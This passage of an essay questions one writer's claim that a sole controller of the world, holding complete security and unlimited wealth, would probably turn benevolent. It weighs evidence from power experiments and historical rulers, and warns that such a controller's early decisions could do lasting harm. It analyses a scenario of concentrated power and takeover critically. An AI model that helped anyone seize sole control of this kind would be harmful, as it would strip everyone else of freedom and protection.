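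### How far the evidence reaches

The best evidence about a sole controller comes from how he or she would get the position. People would compete for it while rivals still exist and money still matters, so what we know about ambitious people in ordinary politics and business applies fairly directly. That evidence suggests a controller would be more ruthless than the average person, though probably not a monster.

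The evidence about what happens afterwards is weaker. The experiments show that power over others can make ordinary people more selfish even when they have nothing to fear, but the experiments lasted hours at most and involved small sums of money. Leopold and the oil states show that a rich ruler may refuse even kindness that would cost him little, but all these rulers still wanted something that money could buy. No ruler has ever had both complete security and unlimited wealth, so nobody has observed the improvement Herd predicts. His estimate of 90 to 99% is therefore a guess, and it seems too high to me, especially if a good outcome has to include freedom as well as comfort.

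Even if Herd is right about the long run, a controller could decide too much in the first years. Herd accepts that the transition might be rough. The controller would have just come through a race against rivals, and might still be frightened, exhausted and angry with those who had tried to stop him or her. In that state, before decades of security could have any softening effect, the controller would decide which governments to remove, whom to punish and what the system should never permit, and some of the people harmed would be dead before the controller came to regret those decisions.
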